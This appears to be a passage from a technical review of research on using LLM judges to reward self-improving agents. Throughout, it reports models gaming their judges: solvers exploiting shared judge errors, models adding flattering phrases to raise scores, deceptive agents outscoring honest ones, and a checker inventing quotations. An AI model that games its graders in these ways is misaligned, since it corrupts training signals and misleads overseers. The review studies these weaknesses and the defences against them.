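More capable judges don't necessarily make more varied mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each was 91% to 93% accurate on a sample from RewardBench, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together were worth only 1.4 independent votes. They all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as chance would predict.

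The errors of these and other leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open models. A panel of six leading and five open models was worth 3.8 votes, more than any other panel that Hossain and colleagues compared on that sample. Yet its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three leading models. Weaker judges make different mistakes, but also more of them. This trade-off also affects groups such as the mixed Qwen and Llama pair in CoMAS.

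Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that trainers cannot, in general, detect errors the judges share by watching for disagreement within the panel. If every judge overrates an answer by 0.2, the judges agree perfectly and their scores are exactly those a better answer would have received, so only an outside check can tell the two cases apart.

They also work out how far a solver can exploit such errors. Suppose it writes $K$ answers to a question and keeps the one that the panel scores highest. If $v$ is the variance of the error in the panel's average score, and the errors have no extreme outliers, the expected overrating of the chosen answer is at most

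$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

apart from any constant error that affects all answers to the question equally. That is 2.4 standard deviations of the error for 16 answers, and 3.7 for 1,000. Adding judges makes $v$ smaller, but only down to the part of the error they share, so a panel slows this kind of gaming without ending it.

### What peers can and cannot grade

These results seem to conflict with evidence that models grade one another well. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), twelve commercial and open models each wrote 35 questions, answered all 420, and scored one another's answers from 1 to 10. To check the scores, the researchers also had the models grade answers to two benchmarks with answer keys.

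Across the twelve models, the average score from peers correlated with accuracy on TruthfulQA much more strongly (0.90) than models' scores for their own answers did (0.54). On GSM8K, the correlation for peer scores was 0.87.

But ranking models is easier than rewarding answers. A model's average covers hundreds of answers and eleven judges, so many individual errors cancel out, whereas rewarding answers requires telling them apart. One of the researchers graded 540 answers to the models' own questions, and these grades had a correlation of 0.52 with the average peer scores. Also, none of the models had been trained to raise its peer scores.

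Margalit and colleagues also found that showing the models' names raised some models' scores and lowered others'. Answers in the first position scored 0.39 points higher than when the order was random, but the same model always held that position, so the model may account for part of the difference. CoMAS largely avoids both biases because its scorers see one solution at a time, without its author's name.

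The judges also differed in how harshly they graded. Correcting for this moved no model by more than two places in the ranking, because every judge had graded every model. In GRPO, a judge's constant harshness cancels out as long as the same judge grades every answer in the group. It doesn't cancel out in CoMAS, which picks scorers at random and compares rewards across the whole batch. Once the agents' standards have diverged, a solver can lose reward because it was assigned a harsh scorer.

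### A judge that answers first

Every judge that Zhou's solver fooled had read the solver's answer before deciding whether it was right. Zhou first tried a prompt that told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if unsure. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained solver's wrong answers, down from 89% with the ordinary prompt.

A stricter procedure worked far better. The judge could still see the solver's answer, but it had to write its own answer before comparing the two, and the procedure accepted the solver's answer only if they matched. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers accepted, fell to 1.2%, and it was 3.5% for a Llama judge using the same procedure.

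In the earlier example of the car, a judge that has already calculated the answer as 40 km/h will reject 45 km/h, however convincing the argument for it. It would accept 45 km/h only if it had made the same mistake in its own calculation.

This gives a limit on the false-positive rate. Let $y$ be the solver's answer and $z$ the judge's own. If $y$ is wrong and $z$ matches it, then $z$ must be wrong as well, so

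$$P(z = y \mid y \text{ wrong}) \;\le\; P(z \text{ wrong} \mid y \text{ wrong}) \;=\; 1 - s$$

where $s$ is the judge's own accuracy on the questions that the solver got wrong. Zhou's judge solved 93% of all the problems, and the solver got about 80% of them wrong. Even if every problem that defeated the judge also defeated the solver, the judge would be wrong on at most 0.07/0.80, or about 9%, of the solver's failures. The observed rate of 1.2% is lower still because two wrong answers often differ.

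The limit also shows that the judge with the first prompt did not follow its instructions. If it had solved the problems independently and then compared answers, it could not have accepted 72% of the mistakes. It was probably adapting its solution to the answer it was shown.

Zhou concludes that the decisive step is for the judge to commit to its own answer before using the solver's. But being able to reason before scoring may also have helped. The original judge had to give its score before it could reason, while the judge that answered first solved 93% of the problems, so it must have been able to work them out. The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of reasoning from that of answering first.

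Zhou also tested a version in which the judge answers the question without seeing the solver's answer, and a program compares the two answers. On the full test set, this judge accepted 97% of the correct answers. It accepted 1.2% of the wrong ones before the solver's training and 1.0% after it, so the solver gained no advantage from the mistakes that had fooled every other judge.

When Zhou used this verdict as the reward, none of about 380 wrong answers passed over three runs of two rounds each. The verdict also prevented gaming in three runs with a Gemma solver and a Qwen judge, where the false-positive rate stayed near 0.5%. The solvers' accuracy did not improve in either set of runs, much as in Zhou's control run with the answer key.

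### When answering first does not help

The judge has to be able to solve the task. Zhou repeated the earlier programming test with Qwen judges of four sizes, each picking the best of 16 programs. The table shows the judge–truth gap for the programs they chose, in percentage points.

| Judge | Scores the program directly | Solves the problem first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 30.8 |
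| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 22.5 |

The smallest judge did worse when it solved the problem first, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The 8B judge improved and the 14B judge hardly improved, but both still had a large gap. Results were similar when each judge had to write its own solution as a complete program instead of a sketch.

Two correct programs may have few lines in common, so the judge can't just check whether the solver's program matches its own. It has to decide whether the solver's program is as good, and the limit of $1-s$ no longer applies. Essays and advice are harder still because they have no final answer to compare. Zhou suggests that a judge might commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead of an answer, but has not tried this.

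The judge's errors must also be largely independent of the solver's. Suppose a judge and a solver are each right on 80% of questions. If their errors are unrelated, the judge is right on 80% of the questions that the solver gets wrong, so it can accept at most 20% of the solver's mistakes. If they fail on exactly the same questions, the judge is right on none of the questions that the solver gets wrong and could accept all of the solver's mistakes, because it rejects a wrong answer only when its own wrong answer is different.

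Zhou's experiment was unusually favourable in this respect because only the judge could reason. In ordinary training both would reason, and the solver's remaining mistakes would tend to be on questions that are also hard for a similar judge. A judge from another model family might fail on different questions, which would raise $s$.

A judge that answers first also works much like a majority vote with one other voter. If the judge shares weights with the solver and is trained along with it, the two could drift towards the same wrong answers, as happened to the model that ended up answering 1 to every question. Two rounds of training are too few to rule this out. A frozen judge would avoid the drift, but it would reject correct answers to any question it could not solve.

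### Adding checks that no answer can persuade

Even when a program can't match a whole answer, it may be able to check part of it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes training that combines such checks with a judge. The team trained models to predict how a computer environment responds to an agent, such as what a terminal prints after a command. A judge compared each prediction with the real output and scored it from 1 to 5 on each of format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality.

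The models learned to raise their scores without making their predictions more accurate. They inserted phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" or repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. So a judge can be gamed even when it has the correct output.

The team responded with three changes. For some of the tasks, part of the reward came from a program that checked whether the prediction was right. The judge had to require an exact match wherever earlier events fully determined the output, so praise there earned nothing. A program also passed the judge only the prediction, without the model's reasoning. The team reports that training was stable after these changes but gives no separate results for each, so it is unclear how much the mechanical checks contributed.

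They may have been too weak to prevent gaming by themselves. The team combined the judge's marks and the checks in a ratio of 9 to 1. If this ratio is a weighting within each reward, with $m$ for the judge's average mark and $c$ equal to 1 when the check passes and 0 when it fails, the reward is

$$r = 0.9 \times 5m + 0.1 \times 25c$$

Raising the average mark by one point then adds 4.5 to the reward, while failing the check subtracts only 2.5. A model that gained a full point through flattery would earn a higher reward even if the flattery made its prediction fail the check.

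*Qwen-AgentWorld* also reports two simpler rewards that worked poorly in training. In one, the judge chose which of two predictions was closer to the real output, and the model learned slowly. In the other, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment, and the model hardly learned. When a prediction was nearly identical to the real output, the judge had no sound basis for its choice, so the reward was mostly noise.

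Another way to combine a judge with mechanical checks is to give the checks a veto. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes systems in which one language model rewrites the instructions of another that reviews contracts or code. No weights change, but the search for higher scores puts pressure on the judge similar to that from training. Each proposed change must first pass fixed checks, which the judge can't overrule. The system then tests the changes that the judge approves and reverses any that lower performance. It reversed six approved changes in about fifty rounds.

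Four rounds of revising the judge's scoring rules brought no lasting gain in these systems. Agreement with reference ratings rose, from 42.6% to 51.9%, only when the judge had to give its reasons before its score. This fits Zhou's finding that the order of a judge's work can matter more than what its prompt asks for. But Wahi used a single model family and mostly small test sets, and ran each test only once.

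A veto would close the loophole in the weighted reward, because a high score from the judge could not make up for a failed check. But it would catch only the faults that someone has written a check for. A program can confirm that an essay is the right length and that its quotations appear in the sources, but the judge must still decide whether the argument holds, and a solver can keep gaming that part of the verdict.

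## Can the judge be trained too without drifting along with the agents?

When mechanical checks cover only part of an answer, a judge has to grade the rest, and the trainer must decide whether to update that judge during training. Freezing the judge keeps its standards from drifting, but it also leaves in place weak spots like those that solvers found in the Countdown experiments. A solver can also improve until nearly all its answers earn the top score, and then the judge no longer separates good answers from better ones. Having the judge answer the question itself before grading does not help if the solver has become better than the judge at answering.

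Training the judge could help it keep up with the agents, but training needs labels, and without ground truth the most readily available labels are the judge's own verdicts. SERL's consistency reward, for example, can reinforce the judge's usual mistakes, while the format reward in Multi-Agent Evolve does not train the judge to be accurate.

### Labels from how an answer came about

Chu and colleagues label which of two answers is better based on how the models produced them, so the judge's scores never directly determine the label. In their system, J-Zero, a challenger writes tasks, a solver answers them, and a judge assigns a score $J(x,y)$ to each answer $y$ to a task $x$. The challenger and solver start from the same Qwen3 base model. Each iteration has three stages.

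1. The challenger trains for 5 steps. Its reward for a task is 1 minus the average score of the solver's answers, less a penalty for tasks that resemble others in the batch.
2. The challenger writes a larger pool of tasks, and the trainer keeps those on which the solver's scores vary most. The solver trains on them for 15 steps, with the judge's score as its reward.
3. The judge trains for 8 steps on pairs of answers to tasks held back for this purpose.

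Half of the judge's pairs are role pairs, in which the solver and the challenger answer the same task. The solver's answer counts as better because only the solver has practised answering. The other half are decomposed pairs, in which the challenger splits a task into three to five smaller ones, the solver answers each, and the challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the one the solver writes in a single attempt. These decomposed pairs should show the judge work slightly above the solver's usual level.

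If $y^+$ is the answer that counts as better and $y^-$ the other, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(J(x,y^+) - J(x,y^-)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same squeezing function as in DPO. Here $\sigma$ of the difference is the probability that the judge gives to $y^+$ being better.

One published task is to plan a week's itinerary in Paris for a family with two children. The challenger splits it into travel, hotels, activities, restaurants and layout. Suppose the judge gives 1.4 to the solver's single-attempt plan and 1.0 to the combined plan (the scores are invented). The combined plan's score is 0.4 lower, which implies a 40% chance that it is better and gives a loss of 0.91. Training raises the combined plan's score relative to the other. If it becomes 0.8 higher, the chance rises to 69% and the loss falls to 0.37.

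But nobody has checked the plans. The solver answers each part separately, so the combined plan might send the family across the city for every meal, and the judge would still learn to prefer it.

### When the assumed order is wrong

To check how often the labels were right, Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in each pair. In the first iteration, its choice matched the label for 87.9% of the role pairs but only 21.1% of the decomposed pairs, because the solver was still too weak for splitting a task to help. Agreement on decomposed pairs stayed below 50% for three iterations and later reached 70% to 80%. Agreement on role pairs fell to about 66% as the tasks became hard for both models.

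With equal numbers of each kind, only about 55% of the first iteration's labels matched Claude's choice, barely better than chance. The bad labels seem to have done little damage, perhaps because the judge trained on only about 500 pairs per iteration. Claude is also a language-model judge, so matching its choice doesn't prove that a label is correct.

Another weakness of role pairs is that their labels are less independent of the judge than they look, and an outside judge might not reveal this. The solver has been trained to produce whatever the current judge rewards. If it has learned to add confident filler, its answers still enter the role pairs as the better ones, and the judge then learns to score filler higher. Decomposed pairs may partly correct this because the challenger writes the combined answer. A judge that had only learned to recognise the solver's style would do well on role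 pairs and badly on decomposed ones.

The judge did not become more biased toward style. On RM-Bench, a separate test for reward models, its accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. The largest gain, from 85.1% to 89.9%, was on pairs in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. This is good evidence against one kind of drift, though the test answers were not written to fool this judge.

### What training the judge added

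Averaged over solvers with 4 and 8 billion parameters, J-Zero scored 4.2 points higher than R-Zero on 11 benchmarks with checkable answers and 8.0 points higher on three open-ended benchmarks, which other language models graded. R-Zero trains on majority votes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training the judge. J-Zero's judge also starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on preference data from people and AI systems. So although J-Zero needs no new data, outside preferences shape its rewards from the first step.

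A comparison with a frozen copy of the same judge is more informative. The table gives average scores for the 4B solver.

| Training | Checkable benchmarks | Open-ended benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero, frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero, role pairs only | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| J-Zero, decomposed pairs only | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| J-Zero, both kinds of pair | 54.4 | 20.8 |

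The frozen judge produced 7.8 of the 9.5 points gained on checkable benchmarks and 6.8 of the 11.2 gained on open-ended ones. Training the judge added the remaining 1.7 and 4.4 points. Training a smaller judge, with 3 billion parameters, added 0.6 and 2.8 points.

The two versions scored about the same for three iterations. Then the frozen-judge version levelled off, while full J-Zero kept improving through all ten iterations. This is the pattern to expect if the solver had caught up with the frozen judge. The solver was probably not only gaming its judge, because it scored better on benchmarks with answer keys.

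However, ten iterations is a short run. It is 150 solver steps, and some of the majority-vote runs took several hundred steps to peak. Chu and colleagues also used the benchmarks to decide when to end training, stopping each method when its average score began to drop. A developer without such benchmarks would need another stopping rule.

The gain also depends on the starting model. Qwen3 base models have had little practice at following instructions, so some of their gain probably came from learning to answer in a useful form. When the solver started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, J-Zero raised its score by only 1.9 points on checkable benchmarks and 0.4 on open-ended ones.

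### Pairs made from hints

Another option is to drop the judge's score. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a proposer to write a question and a short hint. A second model, the generator, answers once without the hint and once with it. DPO then treats the hinted answer as the better one and trains the generator to write such answers without the hint.

The proposer earns more when its hint makes the generator's original answer less likely. For a question $q$, a hint $h$ and an unhinted answer with tokens $a_1,\dots,a_T$, the measure is

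$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the generator's policy. A $\delta$ of 0.05, which is typical of the pairs used in training, means that the hint makes the original answer's tokens about 5% less likely on average. Averaging over tokens and penalising long hints keep the proposer from raising $\delta$ through length alone.

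However, $\delta$ measures how much a hint changes the probabilities of the generator's answers, not whether it makes the generator more accurate. If the generator would correctly answer 40 km/h in the car problem, a hint to average the two speeds makes that answer much less likely. The proposer then earns a high reward, and the resulting pair may train the generator to prefer 45 km/h. Working without a judge means the agents can't game one, but it also means that no judge can reject the bad hint.

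Huang and colleagues train the generator only on the half of the pairs with the lowest $\delta$. They argue that a hint with a very large effect may reveal the answer, and that DPO becomes unstable when the preferred answer is far from what the model would normally write. The filter would remove some misleading hints along with useful ones. The Qwen generator averaged 35.0% across seven scores when trained on the lower half, 34.0% with the upper half and 34.7% with no filter, compared with 34.0% before training. These differences are too small to show that the filter reliably selects better pairs.

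After two rounds, the average rose from 34.0% to 35.4% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.8% to 43.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama's win rate in open-ended conversation rose by 3.7 points, but Qwen's fell by half a point. In Chu and colleagues' own comparison, G-Zero peaked after two iterations and scored below both R-Zero and J-Zero.

The method has a theoretical guarantee, but only for a simplified version in which the filtered pairs are varied enough and mostly labelled correctly. Wrong labels directly weaken the bound. The guarantee therefore assumes that hinted answers are usually better, the main thing one would want to establish.

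### Paying an answer for predicting other answers

Peer prediction, a method that economists developed to get honest reports when nobody can check them, asks a model to predict answers instead of approving them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Two agents answer the same question. A third model, the expert, estimates how likely the second agent's answer is, first without seeing the first agent's answer and then after reading it. If $A_s$ is the first agent's answer (the source) and $A_t$ the second's (the target), the source earns

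$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.2 at first and 0.5 after reading the source's answer. The source earns $\ln(0.5/0.2)$, or about 0.92. If the source's answer instead lowers the probability to 0.1, the source loses $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Every agent takes turns as source and target, and its score combines what it earns as a source.

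This reward avoids one of the earlier collapses. A model that answers 1 to every question earns full reward under majority voting. Under peer prediction, an expert that has seen a few of the model's answers already gives the answer 1 a probability of 1. Seeing another agent's 1 doesn't change that prediction, so the reward is $\ln 1 - \ln 1 = 0$.

The reward also offers a way to train the expert. The program can compare the expert's estimates with the answer the target actually wrote, using a logarithmic score, which is highest on average when the expert reports its true probabilities. Unlike the CoMAS scorer, the expert would then be rewarded for accuracy, but only about what other agents write. If the agents drift towards a shared mistake, a well-trained expert will learn to expect it. Qiu and colleagues did not train the experts in their experiments.

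### What the incentive theorem guarantees

In the simplest version of the theorem, all agents and experts share the same correct beliefs about how the agents' private answers are statistically related. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, so no agent gains on average by being the only one to lie. This is because a lie based on an agent's private answer can't contain more information about the other answers than the private answer itself. Honest reporting also gives every agent at least as high a reward as any other equilibrium.

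But honesty may not be the only equilibrium under that reward. If all agents swapped yes and no, and the expert knew it, each answer would predict the others just as well as before. And if every agent already answers 1 regardless of the question, one that switches to honest answers still earns nothing. The theorem compares honesty only with one agent lying by itself, so it doesn't cover agents that change together, as copies of one model might in training.

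"Honest" here also means reporting what one believes. If most agents sincerely believe the answer is 45 km/h, an agent that says 45 may help the expert predict the others, while an agent that correctly says 40 may mislead it. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed answer can help an expert predict other agents' mistakes, as a good student can often guess where classmates will go wrong. This works only if the expert is capable of making that inference.

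Real models do not share one set of beliefs, so Qiu and colleagues prove a second theorem for agents and experts whose beliefs are independent samples from the same population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if the numbers of agents and experts are both at least

$$16K\log\left(K + \frac{N}{\delta}\right), \qquad \text{where } K = \frac{I_0+L_0}{\epsilon}$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible answers, $\epsilon$ is the most an agent could gain by lying, and $\delta$ is now the chance that the guarantee fails. $I_0$ limits how strongly one answer can point to another, and $L_0$ limits how much beliefs differ. With four possible answers, $I_0+L_0=2$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound requires about 1,470 agents and the same number of experts. The main training experiment used four agents and one expert, so any success there is an empirical finding, not a consequence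 of this theorem. Four copies of one model are also not independent samples of different beliefs.

### Weak experts and dishonest majorities

For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to repair the damage with DPO on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. The answers came from four copies of the original Llama model, one of them instructed to deceive. Although the expert had only 135 million parameters, training on these pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on pairs from an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters. The same training had little effect on a Llama model that had not been made deceptive, so the experiment shows a return to honesty more than an increase in ability.

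Peer prediction became better at separating honest from deceptive answers as the agents grew stronger relative to the expert. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the agents were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because an expert that can't solve a problem itself relies more on its sources, so both honest and misleading sources affect its predictions more. They found the same trend with Wen and colleagues' model, which had been trained on human preferences and gave misleading answers without being prompted to.

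Peer prediction was much worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. The next table gives the correlation between scores and correctness for answers from four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
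| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that such correlations tend to be low when one of the measures is only right or wrong, but this does not explain why the sign changes. With the two largest experts, wrong answers received slightly higher rewards than correct ones, so a trainer could make the reward worse by choosing a better expert. They advise comparing candidate experts on a small set of questions with known answers, which reintroduces ground truth.

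The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction may therefore be weakest on some of the questions for which developers most want a judge.

Deceptive agents could also outscore honest ones when there were enough of them. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four agents, a single deceiver scored below the honest agents, but two or three deceivers scored above them. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest agents scored higher when two of the four agents were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. The deceivers in these tests followed the same instructions but did not agree on a lie. Agents that learn to make the same mistake could be harder to detect.

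### A judge that checks its own reasoning

*RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) returns to the riskier option of training a judge on a model's own verdicts. The judge reads an answer and a rubric, reasons about each criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. A copy of the same model, the checker, then grades the judge's reasoning. GRPO trains the judge on those grades, with no human labels in the reward. After every step, the trainer copies the judge's new weights into the checker.

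In an early version, the checker, like the judge, answered yes or no, in its case to whether the judge had assessed each criterion correctly. The model learned to say yes more often. Between steps 10 and 100, the judge's share of yes verdicts rose from 73% to 79% and its reward from 0.47 to 0.70, while its accuracy improved by only 0.1 points. Because the judge and checker shared the same weights, an update that made the judge more likely to say yes also made the checker more likely to say yes.

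Liu and colleagues then had the checker give one overall score from 0 to 4. The share of yes verdicts stayed almost the same, and the judge's accuracy rose by 6.3 points. Changing the output format removed the easiest shortcut, but the judge and checker could still make the same reasoning mistakes.

To decide when to stop, the researchers used a hidden check based on 100 prompts with about 250 criteria, whose labels people had verified. If $A$ is the judge's accuracy and $e$ the checker's average error as a share of the 0–4 scale, their monitor is

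$$V = \frac{A + 2(1-e)}{3}$$

The checker counts twice because GRPO learns from differences between scores, and both scores in a difference can be wrong. For a 9-billion-parameter judge, $V$ rose from about 0.60 to 0.74 at step 130, then fell to about 0.70 by step 200. The next table shows why accuracy on the hidden check alone would not have been enough.

| Test | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
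|---|---|---|---|
| Hard criteria, used by the monitor | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| All criteria for the same prompts | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Medical answers (HealthBench) | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

The judge kept improving on the hard criteria while it got worse elsewhere. By then the checker had started to give mediocre reasoning a 3 or 4, and it sometimes invented quotations to justify a high score. The judge was most accurate on the hard criteria at step 180, when it had improved on only two of four outside benchmarks. The monitor chose step 130, when the judge had improved on all four. With a Gemma model, the monitor chose the step where accuracy on the hard criteria was highest, so the evidence for the monitor's advantage comes from one run.

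Where a larger model exists, using it as a frozen checker may be a reasonable alternative to training the checker along with the judge. Liu and colleagues conclude that the checker needs to change with the judge, and a frozen copy of the original model was a much weaker checker, raising accuracy on the hard criteria only to 62.7%. But a frozen 27-billion-parameter checker raised it to 73.1%, and the judge's results hardly declined by the end of training. The judge trained with this larger checker did better than the jointly trained one in pairwise comparisons and on summaries, but worse on HealthBench, where it fell below the untrained model.

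The RecurSE experiments test for drift but only indirectly for gaming. The judge graded answers that other models had written beforehand, and no solver was learning to fool it. When the researchers used the trained judge to label preference pairs for a 27-billion-parameter model, that model improved by 0.6 to 2.4 points on three benchmarks. The untrained judge's labels lowered one of these scores by 1.9 points and raised the others by less than a point. The training was one round of DPO on fixed pairs, so the model could not adapt to the judge over many updates.

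### Replacing a judge only after an outside test

If some ground truth is available, it can also determine when a new judge takes over. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way in a search for better agent programs, which edits the code around a language model but not the model's weights. One judge stays frozen for a whole phase while possible successors develop alongside the agents. At the end of the phase, a successor replaces the judge only if it scores higher on a fixed set of human or mechanical labels. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old judge, so the search does not mix scores from two judges.

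If each judge's measured score is within $\eta$ of its true score on those labels, a replacement can be worse than the old judge by at most $2\eta$. If $\eta$ is 2 points, for example, the replacement can be at most 4 points worse. This limits drift only on cases like those in the labelled set, and an agent may still find mistakes that the judge makes on other cases.

Iacob and colleagues trained judges to reject AI-generated work that earlier judges had accepted. In one experiment, agents wrote scientific papers and a judge decided which to accept. The judge from a search with a fixed standard accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. Each time the new system replaced its judge, it collected the AI-written papers that the old judge had accepted and rewarded later judges for rejecting them. The final judge accepted about 30% of its own system's AI-written papers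 and 32% of human ones. Its decisions matched the real outcomes for about 80% of the human papers, but it was too strict overall, since half of those papers had been successful. The method also treats every collected AI-written paper as deserving rejection, which teaches the judge a mistake whenever such a paper was good.
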